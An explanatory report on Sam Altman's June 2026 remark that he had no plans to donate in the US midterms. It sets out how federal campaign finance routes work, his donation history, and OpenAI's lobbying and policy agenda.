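# Sam Altman's decision not to donate to the 2026 US midterm elections

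## What Altman said, and how money reaches a US election

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On Wednesday 3 June 2026, during a day of meetings on Capitol Hill, he told reporters that he had no plans to give money in that year's midterms, the congressional elections held halfway through a president's term. All 435 House seats and about a third of Senate seats were up for election on 3 November, and the results would determine control of Congress.

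By contrast, other Silicon Valley billionaires had promised large sums to influence the result, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was backing Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favours light, nationally uniform rules for AI. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them.

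Altman could have afforded to donate. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that tracks corporate influence on government and is critical of him, lists his net worth as $3.4 billion, Forbes's estimate for July 2026. He left Stanford at 19 to start a company, took over the start-up investor Y Combinator at 28 and founded OpenAI with Elon Musk and others in 2015. In May 2023 he told a congressional hearing that the government should license the most powerful AI systems, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese digest of a later interview.

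### The statement of 3 June

Reporters asked Altman about his own political donations after he met Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent. He answered, "I don't think I have plans."

Altman also expressed understanding for people in his industry who had pledged money to campaigns, given the growing opposition to the industry. He argued that people could not hold OpenAI to a different standard from all its competitors, and that OpenAI had to be able to fight back if those competitors tried to gang up on it with money. The fullest record of these remarks is Sina Finance's *OpenAI首席执行官称自己不打算为2026年美国中期选举捐* (2026), a Chinese wire item from the next day.

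He then added that he would very much like the rules as a whole to change: "I would love to see money out of politics in general." This English wording comes from Everhem's *Why Sam Altman is Keeping His Wallet Closed for the 2026 Midterms* (2026). Everhem is a content aggregator and a weak source on its own, but the quote agrees with the Chinese text.

Some coverage soon made the first part of Altman's statement sound firmer than it was. Despite its headline, JurisHour's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Rules Out Political Donations for 2026 US Elections* reports only that he "does not intend" to contribute. Altman's words support the headline from the news aggregator Techmeme, reproduced in Latent Space's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from PAC, says no plans for midterm donations* (2026), that he "has no plans to put money into the 2026 US midterms". He described his intentions as they stood in June,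 and hedged even that with "I don't think". He made no commitment about the future, so a later donation would not have broken a promise.

Altman sounded firmer in an October interview with *Decoded*, a Politico programme. According to Huxiu, he said that he no longer gives to any political candidate and that throwing money at politics would not make the public feel better about AI. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026), an article for the conservative site Townhall, also presented him as conceding that the industry's political spending had failed. The October remark goes further than the June one because it describes a settled practice with no end date. It may also be narrower, because candidates are only one possible recipient of political money. Huxiu's summary heading states more broadly that he has stopped political donations, but the sentence beneath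 it mentions only candidates. Huxiu's text is a condensed translation, which is not enough to determine which he meant.

Altman's defence of other donors is compatible with his wish for new rules, though he named no particular reform in the remarks that the press reported. Someone can want money out of politics and still think that nobody should have to stop donating while their opponents continue. US politicians who denounce super PACs and accept their help have long reasoned this way. Altman's own abstention is harder to explain, since he was, in a small way, holding back while others gave. It can't easily be explained by treating his giving as a private matter and the "fight back" remark as being about the company, because OpenAI had published a post two days earlier stressing that it had not donated to super PACs, as Hoodline (2026) reported. The people connected with OpenAI who were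 fighting back with money were therefore individuals, Brockman above all, and Altman was defending their freedom to do something he did not plan to do himself.

### The visit to Washington

Altman had asked for the meeting with Sanders, which lasted nearly an hour in the senator's office, according to *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune. On Monday of that week, Sanders had announced that he would introduce a bill to give taxpayers a 50% stake in leading AI companies, Punchbowl News reported in *AI giants face Dem backlash* on the morning of the meeting. The companies' stock would go into a public wealth fund to spread the gains from AI across the population. People with knowledge of the conversation told the Associated Press that Altman agreed the public should have equity in AI companies and offered to work with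 Sanders to promote the general idea, but could not support the 50% figure.

Two days later President Donald Trump also took up the subject, telling reporters on Air Force One that he was interested in "a partnership with the American public" over AI and that executives from the leading companies would probably visit the White House the following week to discuss it. Sanders has made the influence of rich donors a main theme of his campaigns for decades, so a billionaire who had just met him could expect to be asked about donations.

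Altman also met with House Speaker Mike Johnson, House and Senate Democratic leaders Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, and other House Democrats who work on AI policy. Semafor reported that he was promoting OpenAI's blueprint for federal oversight of AI, which includes mandatory review of models. The day before, Trump had signed an executive order that suggested, but did not require, that AI companies share their newest models with the government for a 30-day review before release. By September the administration had developed a voluntary framework that could give officials access for up to 30 days, and had used it to review an OpenAI model called Astra. Altman confirmed the review in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), noting that the process was voluntary and adding, "But we of course did it."

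The AI companies wanted Congress to pass a law, partly because states were passing a patchwork of AI laws. Earlier Republican attempts to override state AI laws with a federal law or order, known as preemption, had lost momentum. OpenAI had moved to what Semafor calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would build on existing state measures, including a relatively strong Illinois law that OpenAI's rival Anthropic also supports.

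Congress had little time left to pass anything in 2026. Asked whether it could, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, answered, "It's June." Many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they might control the House or Senate and have more say over the text. Some in the party had taken positions much less friendly to the industry than the one Altman encountered in Jeffries's office, and Punchbowl News predicted "a reckoning" for AI companies if Democrats won Congress.

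Voters were uneasy too. "From a political standpoint, the public has turned against AI," Senator Gary Peters of Michigan told Semafor. Two days before the Sanders meeting, Altman had stood beside Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, at the building site of a large data centre, a project that Representative Rashida Tlaib, also of Michigan, called "disgusting". All of this gave AI executives ordinary commercial reasons to care who won in November, and they had several lawful ways to act on them.

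### How money reaches a federal election

US law regulates political money according to who receives it. Money given to a candidate, a party or an ordinary political action committee (PAC) is a direct contribution, or "hard money". Congress caps these contributions, and the names of larger donors become public. Money that pays for election advertising independently of the candidates has no cap because of court rulings in 2010. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) publishes and polices the financial reports of federal campaigns and committees, and adjusts several of the caps for inflation every two years. The limits below are for the 2025–26 election cycle. Lobbying, which is paid contact with officials to influence policy, falls under a separate law, but it is relevant here because the same companies pay for it, often with the same goals.

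| Route | Who may give or pay | Limit for one person, 2025–26 | What the public learns | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House or Senate candidate | Citizens, permanent residents, PACs, parties | $3,500 per election | Name, address, employer and occupation of donors above $200 | Quarterly, with extra reports around the election |
| National party committee | Citizens, permanent residents, PACs | $44,300 a year per committee, with higher limits for special accounts | Same details | Monthly |
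| Ordinary PAC | Citizens, permanent residents, other PACs | $5,000 a year | Same details | Monthly or quarterly in an election year |
| Super PAC | Citizens, permanent residents, most companies, unions, nonprofits | None | Same details, plus the committee's spending | Donors monthly or quarterly; large election spending within 24 or 48 hours |
| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Anyone, though foreign money may not pay for election work | None | Usually no donors' names | Yearly tax return, months after the year ends |
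| Lobbying | Any company, group or person | None | Amount spent, issues, names of lobbyists | Within 20 days of the end of each quarter |

### Direct contributions

The $3,500 limit applies separately to the primary and the general election, so one person may give a House candidate $7,000 across the two. A run-off adds another $3,500. Donors must use their own money, and it is a crime to give in someone else's name. No rule limits how many candidates a person may support.

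Party limits are higher. Each major party has three national committees, one for the party as a whole and one for each chamber of Congress, and a donor may give each committee $44,300 a year. Each committee may also keep separate accounts for legal costs and for its buildings, and the main committee has another for the presidential convention. The limit for each of these seven accounts is $132,900 a year. A donor who gave the maximum to every national account of one party would give $1,063,200 in a year, all of it hard money.

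Such a donor can give to several accounts with one cheque. Candidates and parties can set up a joint fundraising committee, which divides a large payment among its members, each of which may keep no more than its own legal limit. News reports sometimes mention a gift of several hundred thousand dollars "to a candidate". Such a gift can be lawful despite being far above $7,000 because most of the money goes to party committees.

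An ordinary PAC collects gifts of up to $5,000 a year from each donor and can give money to candidates. Once it has enough donors and has supported enough candidates, it can give each candidate up to $5,000 per election, which is more than an individual can give. Many large companies run a PAC. The company can pay the PAC's running costs, but the money for candidates must come from voluntary gifts, mostly from the company's managers and shareholders.

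Altman's statement of 3 June is easy to check for gifts to candidates, because campaigns disclose them fairly quickly. Candidates on the ballot filed quarterly reports in 2026 and an extra one on 22 October, which covered gifts up to 14 October. In the last weeks before an election, a campaign must also report any gift of $1,000 or more within 48 hours. If Altman had given a candidate the maximum at any time in the cycle, his name would have appeared in a public database within a few months, with OpenAI listed as his employer.

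### Super PACs

Super PACs may accept unlimited money from individuals, companies and unions, but they may not give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them. The FEC judges whether an advertisement was coordinated by looking at who paid for it, what it contains and how far the campaign took part in shaping it. Critics consider the limits on coordination weak. Campaigns can post footage and preferred messages on public websites for friendly super PACs to find, and since 2024 the FEC has let campaigns coordinate door-to-door canvassing with outside groups.

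Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, discusses gifts of $25 million each to the super PAC Leading the Future. Each is about 3,571 times the $7,000 that one person could give one House candidate for the 2026 primary and general election combined. Giving $7,000 to both major-party candidates in all 435 House districts would cost a donor $6.09 million, less than a quarter of one $25 million gift.

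The $7,000 goes into the candidate's own account to spend as the candidate chooses, while the $25 million stays with a super PAC that the candidate does not control. The super PAC often pays more for television time, because federal law entitles candidates, but not outside groups, to a station's lowest rate near an election. Even so, a super PAC with $25 million can outspend both campaigns in a typical House primary. MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump, raised far more than that, a record $200 million in eight months, according to the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute that favours tighter campaign finance rules.

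Super PACs have to name their donors, but sometimes not until months after a gift. In a year without regular federal elections, a super PAC may file only two reports, so a gift from July 2025 could stay out of public view until 31 January 2026. The rule that late gifts must be reported within 48 hours applies to candidates' campaigns but not to super PACs. A donor who gave to a super PAC on 15 October 2026 did not have to appear in any report until 3 December, a month after the vote. Voters could see the committee's large advertising purchases, which must be reported to the FEC within a day or two, but not who had just paid for them.

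Altman's June answer, on any natural reading, covers donations to super PACs. He was responding to questions about colleagues and rivals whose money was going mainly to those committees, and he did not distinguish between the committees and candidates. If he really did limit his October statement to candidates, it would leave him free to give to super PACs.

### Nonprofits that need not name donors

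501(c)(4) groups are named after the paragraph of the US tax code that covers "social welfare" organisations, which include many advocacy groups. They may campaign for and against candidates as long as this is not their primary activity. The tax authorities have never set a clear numerical limit, and many political lawyers advise their clients to keep election work below half of spending. Advertisements that praise or attack a politician's position on an issue, without asking for a vote, often don't count as election work.

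Donors value the privacy. The group files a yearly tax return, but the public copy omits donors' names, and since 2020 the group has not had to send those names to the tax authorities either. The return for 2026 is due in May 2027, and an extension can delay it until November, a year after the election. However, a nonprofit that spends directly on a federal race must report the spending to the FEC and name donors who gave more than $200 to influence federal elections. It does not have to name donors who gave for its general work.

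A nonprofit may also give to a super PAC. The super PAC then accurately reports the nonprofit as its donor, but the report gives little information about where the money originally came from. Journalists call this "dark money". Networks on both sides of an issue commonly pair a super PAC with a 501(c)(4) group under a similar name, so donors can choose how visible to be.

Someone who says he has no plans to put money into the midterms would normally mean this route as well, but nobody outside the organisation could confirm that from public records. No evidence suggests that Altman used it, but finding no gifts from him in FEC filings would not rule it out.

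### Company money and lobbying

Congress has barred companies from giving their own money to federal candidates since 1907, and the ban also covers party committees' ordinary accounts. A company can set up a PAC, as described above, or give unlimited sums to super PACs and nonprofits. Companies that hold federal contracts may not give to super PACs either. That could matter to AI developers, because several sell to the government. OpenAI won a $200 million contract from the Defense Department in June 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project. The contractor ban applies only to the legal entity that holds the contract, though, and the FEC has allowed gifts from a parent company whose subsidiary did the government work. Executives can still give their own money.

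Altman's answer on 3 June was about his own donations and did not commit OpenAI to anything. An executive's decision not to donate does not change what his company may lawfully do.

Lobbying is the route closest to what Altman was doing in Washington that day, and it has no spending limit. Companies report each quarter how much they spent, which issues and bills they worked on, which chambers or agencies they contacted, and which lobbyists they used. The reports do not name the officials the lobbyists met. OpenAI spent $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $560,000 a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $1.6 million, up from $360,000, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Meta, the largest spender among the big technology companies, spent $7.1 million.

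These sums are small beside a $25 million super PAC gift, but they recur every quarter and pay for conversations with the people writing the law, which an election advertisement cannot provide. A chief executive can have those conversations without legally becoming a lobbyist, because the law counts an employee as one only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of his working time for the company over three months. OpenAI has to include the cost of meetings like those of 3 June in its quarterly total, but it does not have to disclose that Altman attended them.

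## Altman's own record of political giving

Altman has been a political donor for most of his adult life. In October 2008, when he was 23, he made his earliest recorded gifts, $250 and then $200, to the campaign against Proposition 8, the California ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage. Until the autumn of 2024, nearly all his money went to Democrats. Since then he has given much smaller amounts to both parties, apart from $1 million for Trump's inauguration.

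### A Democratic donor

Much of his early giving was in California politics. SomaliScan's *Altman, Sam*, a third-party copy of federal and California records up to October 2024, lists $2,500 given in 2016 to Scott Wiener, a state senate candidate who later wrote an AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. In 2018 Altman gave $7,300 to Eleni Kounalakis, who was running for lieutenant governor, and $10,000 to Gavin Newsom's campaign for governor. These amounts are minimums, because many entries appear two or three times with the same date and amount, and some repeats may be separate gifts.

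In 2018, Altman gave $2,700 each to two congressional candidates who were not Democrats, according to The Daily Dot's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman only donated to two senators in 2023*. They were Alyse Galvin, an Alaska independent endorsed by the state Democratic Party, and Patrick McHenry, a North Carolina Republican who later chaired the House Financial Services Committee.

Altman became a large donor in 2019. In the Democratic presidential primary, he gave to Kamala Harris, Cory Booker, Jay Inslee, Elizabeth Warren and Andrew Yang. He began donating to support Joe Biden late, giving more than $100,000 in the last month before the 2020 election. He gave more than $700,000 in total that year, far more than in any other year up to 2023. Most of the money went to Biden's joint fundraising committee and to two super PACs: Senate Majority PAC, which works to elect Democratic senators, and the liberal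 AB PAC. Altman's colleagues and rivals were also funding super PACs in 2026.

Altman made about $224,000 in federal political donations in 2022. That March he also gave at least $32,400 to Michael Shellenberger, an independent running for governor of California against Newsom, the Democrat Altman had supported in 2018.

The Daily Dot put Altman's 2023 giving at just under $300,000, mostly $200,000 for Biden's re-election, $41,000 for the Democratic National Committee and $41,000 spread over the party's committees in 39 states and Washington, DC. That total probably counts some money twice. SomaliScan lists a payment of $1,021 on 14 June 2023, the same day he gave $100,000 to Biden's joint fundraising committee. Forty payments of that size, one per committee, would total almost exactly $41,000, which suggests that the state parties' money was their share of the Biden gift, and the national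 committee's $41,000 may have been another share. If so, Altman gave little more than $200,000 in 2023, slightly less than the year before.

Altman gave directly to only two members of Congress that year, both of whom worked on AI. They were Maria Cantwell, then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona, who had left the Democratic party and belonged to the Senate's AI caucus.

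### Money for both parties

As late as June 2024, Altman made a $6,600 payment through ActBlue, which processes online donations to Democrats. That October he gave $3,300, then the legal limit per candidate for one election, to each of two Republican senators, Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Massoglia (2025) named these two in *Money in Politics Roundup*, an analysis for the Brennan Center, but there may have been others. SomaliScan lists eight payments of $3,300 on 22 October 2024. Three carry the committee number of WinRed, ActBlue's Republican counterpart, and probably duplicate entries under the candidates' own numbers, which would leave five recipients.

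After Trump won, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed on 13 December that Altman would give $1 million to the inaugural fund. "President Trump will lead our country into the age of AI," Altman said. The headline on Fortune's *Sam Altman says Trump will ‘lead our country into the age of* (2024) credited the gift to OpenAI, but the Associated Press story beneath it described a personal donation. Massoglia calls it his largest political contribution. Inaugural committees pay for ceremonies and parties, so the gift was not legally a campaign contribution, and the law does not limit how much one person may give.

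Altman's gift was not unusual. Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million, Microsoft gave $750,000, and the fund raised $245 million, more than double the previous record. Meta had announced its gift the day before Altman's. A technology executive who gave nothing would have stood out, so the gift is poor evidence of enthusiasm for Trump, despite the statement.

In 2025 Altman gave the legal maximum to four more Republicans in Congress, and in March he reportedly hosted an AI-themed fundraiser for Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia. The best figure for the cycle comes from a San Francisco Chronicle count of federal, state and local gifts. *AI高層政治捐款積極 兩黨皆涉足* (2026), an article in 星島日報 (Sing Tao Daily), relays the count in Chinese. The Chronicle found eight gifts from Altman totalling $31,100, with $17,100 going to Democrats and $14,000 to Republicans. The largest was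 $7,000 to Warner. The four Republicans whom Massoglia names probably account for the whole Republican share, since four gifts of $3,500, the maximum for a single election, total exactly $14,000.

| Recipient | When | Amount | Connection with AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Cantwell (Democrat, Washington) | 2023 | $3,300 | Chaired the Senate Commerce Committee |
| Kyrsten Sinema (independent, Arizona) | October 2023 | $3,300 | Member of the Senate AI caucus |
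| Ted Cruz (Republican, Texas) | October 2024 | $3,300 | Central to the 2025 fight over a federal ban on state AI rules |
| Marsha Blackburn (Republican, Tennessee) | October 2024 | $3,300 | Central to the same fight |
| Thom Tillis (Republican, North Carolina) | 2025 | Probably $3,500 | The only senator who did not vote to drop the ban |
| Brett Guthrie (Republican, Kentucky) | 2025 | Probably $3,500 | Chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee; backed the ban |
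| Darin LaHood (Republican, Illinois) | 2025 | Probably $3,500 | Promoted measures against Chinese AI competitors |
| Mike Rounds (Republican, South Dakota) | 2025 | Probably $3,500 | Member of the Senate's bipartisan AI working group |
| Mark Warner (Democrat, Virginia) | 2025–26 cycle | $7,000 | Vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee; has introduced AI bills |

The ban in the table was a moratorium on state AI regulation that Republicans put into Trump's budget bill in 2025. It would have been a large victory for the industry. The Senate voted to remove it, with only Tillis opposed. Cruz, Blackburn, Rounds, Cantwell and Warner therefore all voted against the industry's position, although Altman had given money to the first four and helped Warner with fundraising. Blackburn proposed the amendment that removed the moratorium.

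Altman's donations this cycle were also small by his own standards. The Chronicle's total for the whole cycle is less than a twentieth of what he gave in 2020 alone. He had nearly stopped giving before anyone asked him about it in June, so his answer described what he was already doing more than a new decision.

### "Politically homeless"

On 4 July 2025 Altman wrote on X that he was "politically homeless", as Lutz (2025) reported in the Fortune article *Sam Altman slams Democratic Party, declares himself ‘politically homeless’*. He said he was proud to be American, adding that he was "not big on identities", and criticised the Democrats for drifting away from innovation and entrepreneurship. He also said he believed in "technocapitalism", which Lutz describes as a philosophy that values both creating wealth and prosperity for everyone. Fortune used generative AI for the first draft of the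 article before an editor checked it, so Altman's quoted words deserve more weight than the explanation around them. The article also discusses resentment of regulation and of hostility to billionaires, but as motives of Silicon Valley leaders in general.

Altman's donations give some support to the view that he was a Democrat until 2023, began giving to Republicans in late 2024, and broke publicly with the Democratic Party in 2025. The most interesting evidence is his gift to Shellenberger, which seems to reflect real dissatisfaction with the Democrats who ran California. Altman made it eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Shellenberger, an independent who lost the race for governor, could do little for an AI company. The gift to Cruz was also more than a courtesy, because Cruz was in a contested race and received the money while it could still help him.

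But most of the record has a simpler explanation, which is that Altman gave to legislators with power over his business, and more of them were Republicans after the 2024 election. He was already doing this when his loyalties were not in doubt, with gifts to McHenry in 2018 and to Cantwell and Sinema in 2023, the year he also gave $200,000 to re-elect Biden. An executive who wants a hearing from a committee chair can give him $3,500 without sharing his politics.

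Altman did not say in the post that he had become a Republican, and the nearly even split of his donations in 2025–26 is consistent with belonging to neither party. His donations can't show how he votes, but they do show that he stopped giving large sums to help Democrats win and did not start giving comparable sums to help Republicans, at least under his own name.

### The Tools for Humanity gift

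Tools for Humanity, a company Altman helped to found, gave $5 million to the pro-Trump super PAC MAGA Inc. a week before Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025. The company makes devices that scan a person's iris to prove that an online account belongs to a human, and it developed the cryptocurrency Worldcoin alongside them. As of October 2025, Massoglia writes, the donation was the only contribution the company had disclosed in federal filings.

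The Revolving Door Project describes Altman as the company's co-founder and chair. Neither it nor Massoglia reports who proposed or approved the gift. A chair would normally know about a $5 million payment to a president's super PAC, but that is an inference, and Altman was not the company's chief executive. Tools for Humanity had its own reasons to want the new administration's goodwill. It had kept its cryptocurrency out of the United States while the rules there were uncertain, and it launched there in the spring of 2025.

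On 21 January, the day after the inauguration, Altman stood beside Trump to announce Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres. In March he attended a dinner for donors at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. The timing suggests a link but does not establish that the $5 million paid for either invitation, particularly as Altman had also given $1 million himself.

Some accounts treat the company's money as Altman's. The Brennan Center includes him among the AI interests that have given millions to MAGA Inc. He is not known to have given to the super PAC personally, so this presumably refers to the gift from Tools for Humanity. The Chronicle's count, which covered OpenAI, Anthropic and their executives, evidently left out the $5 million, since that sum is about 160 times the total the newspaper gave for Altman. Both treatments are defensible, but they give very different impressions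 of his role.

The company is legally a separate donor, so MAGA Inc. has to report the gift under the name Tools for Humanity, and a search for Altman's name would miss it. His June answer concerned his own money, so Tools for Humanity could have given another $5 million the next day without contradicting anything he said. The gift fell within the 2025–26 election cycle, which began on 1 January 2025, and MAGA Inc., which supports a president who cannot run again, was free to spend the money on the midterms.

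### Whether the June statement held

As of 5 December 2026, whether Altman donated after the 3 June statement is unverified. The figures above come from journalists, researchers and a third-party copy of older records, not from a search of the FEC's own database. They include no donation from him dated after the statement, but they don't rule one out.

The Chronicle's count is the closest thing to a test, but it came too early. Sing Tao Daily published its account on 6 October, and candidates' reports for July through September were not due until 15 October. For most candidates, the count could therefore include gifts only up to 30 June, less than four weeks after Altman spoke. If his Republican donations date from 2025, the remaining gifts are $7,000 to Warner and $10,100 to other Democrats. The Warner money may well date from the March 2025 fundraiser. The article does not name the recipients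 of the $10,100 or date the gifts, so some of it may have been given after 3 June.

Altman is also missing from Transformer's *OpenAI*, a list of federal political donations by OpenAI employees as it stood on 4 June 2026. His absence means very little, because the list covers only four recipients, omits even the donations he is known to have made, and dates from the day after the statement.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a report by a group that wants tighter rules on political money, names Altman among the companies and people who together gave over $180 million to the industry's super PACs and "dark money" groups ahead of the midterms. The report does not say how much he gave. His inclusion is hard to reconcile with a count in which his largest gift was $7,000, unless the group included the Tools for Humanity money or knew of a gift missing from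 public records. The claim is too vague to show that he went against his June answer, especially as he could have given the money earlier.

A proper check of Altman's donations would start with the FEC's database of individual contributions, filtered for gifts dated after 3 June 2026. It would have to cover both "Sam" and "Samuel" Altman and more than one employer. SomaliScan lists his employer as Y Combinator, which he left years ago, and campaigns sometimes report the wrong employer, according to a note on Transformer's *$274,451 in individual donations to AI-related political spending organizations*. Searching by city and postcode as well would help to separate him from other people with the same name.

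One cheque to a joint fundraising committee can produce dozens of entries under the names of committees that the donor never dealt with, as the Biden gift of 2023 illustrates. Someone checking the record has to trace these entries back to the original payment to avoid counting it twice and to establish when Altman made it. A share that reached a state party in July could come from a cheque he wrote in May.

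The reports due on 3 December cover gifts received between 15 October and 23 November, so a search on election day would have missed much of the campaign's final weeks. Even in early December, the recipients' own reports are a safer source than the searchable database, which takes longer to update. Gifts from the last weeks of the year will appear in reports due on 31 January 2027.

Even if a search found no federal donations from Altman, it would not rule out state ones. After finding Brown's federal donations, Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, searched state databases and found another $5,300 for Blackburn, who was by then running for governor of Tennessee. Altman has given to state candidates since 2016, so his state records are worth searching too, especially in California. A gift to a candidate for governor is a political donation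 but does not go into the congressional midterms, so whether it would count against his answer depends on how one reads that answer.

The search would miss other kinds of support. If Altman gave to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, no public filing would normally name him. Donations from a company he part-owns would be listed under the company's name, and if he hosted another fundraiser like the one for Warner, the guests' donations would be listed under the guests' names.

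## What OpenAI does in politics without campaign donations

OpenAI published its policy on political donations on 1 June, two days before reporters asked Altman about his. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), the company said that it had given nothing to super PACs or to "political candidates or campaigns". It also had no employee-funded PAC, as many large companies do. The company added, "If our approach changes in the future we will be transparent about it."

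In the same post, OpenAI said that its employees were free to donate to candidates or advise them, and that they spoke only for themselves when they did. It described Brockman and his wife Anna's support for Leading the Future as personal, and said that no outside political group spoke for the company. Critics dispute how separate the company and the super PAC are. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its part in creating the super PAC network.

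Companies cannot legally donate to federal candidates, so OpenAI's claim that it hadn't donated to candidates matters mainly in states such as California, which let companies donate to state candidates. Its claim about super PACs reflects more of a choice, because most companies can legally give them any amount.

The post did not mention whether OpenAI itself gave to 501(c)(4) nonprofits, which do not have to name their donors. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had addressed this in a memo to staff in February, the week that Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a group campaigning for more AI regulation. Gold reported in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* that Lehane told CNN OpenAI was giving to neither PACs nor 501(c)(4) groups, because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. By that account, OpenAI did intend to spend money on politics,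 but not through organisations that other people ran.

### The ban on gifts from federal contractors

Federal contractors may not give to super PACs, federal candidates, parties or other political committees. In 2017 the FEC fined Suffolk Construction, a Massachusetts builder, $34,000 for giving $200,000 to a super PAC that supported Hillary Clinton. The ban starts when a company begins negotiating for a contract and lasts until the work is complete or the talks end. A contractor's executives and a PAC funded by its employees may still give. The ban does not cover state and local elections.

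OpenAI does business with both the military and Congress. Besides the $200 million Defense Department deal of June 2025, it signed a $3.5 million agreement with US Cyber Command that October, according to Ithildin, a third-party compilation of records about the company. Using House records, Stan (2026) reported in *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT* that ChatGPT accounted for about 90% of Congress's visible AI spending.

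Whether this business puts OpenAI under the ban depends on which OpenAI company signed each deal and what it signed. The Defense Department named OpenAI Public Sector LLC as its supplier, but a different company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, files the lobbying reports. After Chevron gave $2.5 million to a Republican super PAC in 2012, the FEC dismissed a complaint about the gift because the parent company had made it and a subsidiary held the government contracts. OpenAI could make the same argument if the company that donated had enough income from other customers.

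Both defence deals are "other transaction agreements", which Congress created as an alternative to ordinary procurement contracts, and it is unclear whether the FEC would treat them as contracts under the donation ban. The ban may well cover the subsidiary that supplies the Pentagon and leave another OpenAI company free to donate, but neither point is settled.

The ban on donations by federal contractors doesn't explain the policy well. Even if the ban applied to all of OpenAI, the company could still set up an employee-funded PAC, as Microsoft and Google, both large federal contractors, have done. OpenAI has chosen not to. A company that believed the law barred it from giving would also have had little reason to talk about its approach changing. Legal caution may have played some part, but Lehane gave control as the reason.

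### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI's federal lobbying has grown every year since it began reporting any, in the last quarter of 2023.

| Year | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None reported | None reported | None reported | $260,000 | $260,000 |
| 2024 | $340,000 | $480,000 | $430,000 | $510,000 | $1.76 million |
| 2025 | $560,000 | $620,000 | $920,000 | $890,000 | $2.99 million |
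| 2026 | $1.02 million | $1.2 million | Only a combined figure (below) | Due January 2027 | $2.22 million to June |

The figures up to September 2025 come from Ithildin's copy of the filings, and the figure for the last quarter of 2025 comes from OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026). The figure for early 2026 comes from the Revolving Door Project, and the figure for the spring comes from Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*. OpenAI spent almost 90% more in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, but its spending was still modest for its size. Issue One found that five other companies spent more than OpenAI from April to June: Meta (nearly $6 million), Alphabet ($5.3 million), Microsoft (about $3 million), Anthropic ($1.97 million) and Nvidia ($1.25 million).

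*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the government watchdog POGO, put the combined lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September 2026, 22% more than in the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for April to June, but the three companies' own reports for those months total only $4.4 million. POGO probably also counted the reports of the outside firms that the companies hire.

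Adding outside lobbyists' fees to a company's own quarterly total can count them twice, because that total is supposed to include them already. Ithildin's estimate that OpenAI spent $6.95 million on lobbying from 2023 to 2025 may have this problem. It adds the fees of three firms, DLA Piper, Akin Gump and Miller Strategies, to the $5.01 million that OpenAI itself reported.

OpenAI also hired lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026).

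OpenAI's official lobbying reports show little about what it lobbies for. In the last quarter of 2025 it listed four lobbyists, who contacted both chambers of Congress, the White House and the Commerce and Labor departments. Under "specific lobbying issues" it entered only broad subjects such as artificial intelligence, copyright, cybersecurity, privacy, and cloud computing and infrastructure. It named no bill and stated no position. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, linked the $920,000 OpenAI spent on lobbying in the previous quarter to its need for federal help building data centres and for light regulation of how it uses copyrighted work. That reading is plausible, but nobody could infer it from the form alone.

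### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's published positions changed considerably within a year. In 2025 OpenAI and Google pushed for the moratorium on state AI regulation that the Senate later removed from Trump's budget bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The companies argued that differing state laws would create legal uncertainty and hold back innovation. Anthropic opposed the moratorium.

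In January 2026 Lehane addressed policy proposals to midterm candidates of both parties, Semafor reported. The proposals included free access to basic AI tools, a national tracker of productivity gains from AI, and age verification for children. Giving candidates a ready-made platform costs almost nothing and would not appear in campaign finance reports.

On 3 June, the day Altman was on Capitol Hill, OpenAI (2026) published a fuller public policy agenda. It asked Congress for a comprehensive federal law on the most advanced AI models. The law would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, to evaluate the most capable of them. CAISI would also set up a system of independent assessors and give priority to monitoring progress towards "recursive self improvement", meaning AI that improves itself. Once the law was in place, OpenAI wanted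 it to override state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". The agenda also covered independent audits of child safety, disclosure rules for some AI-generated political advertising, and electricity tariffs that would make data centres pay the costs they create.

OpenAI still wanted preemption, but a narrower kind. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Under the 2026 proposal, states would lose power only over the risks that a federal law covered, and only after Congress had passed that law. But if Congress passed a weak law and called it comprehensive, states could no longer enact stricter safety rules for advanced models.

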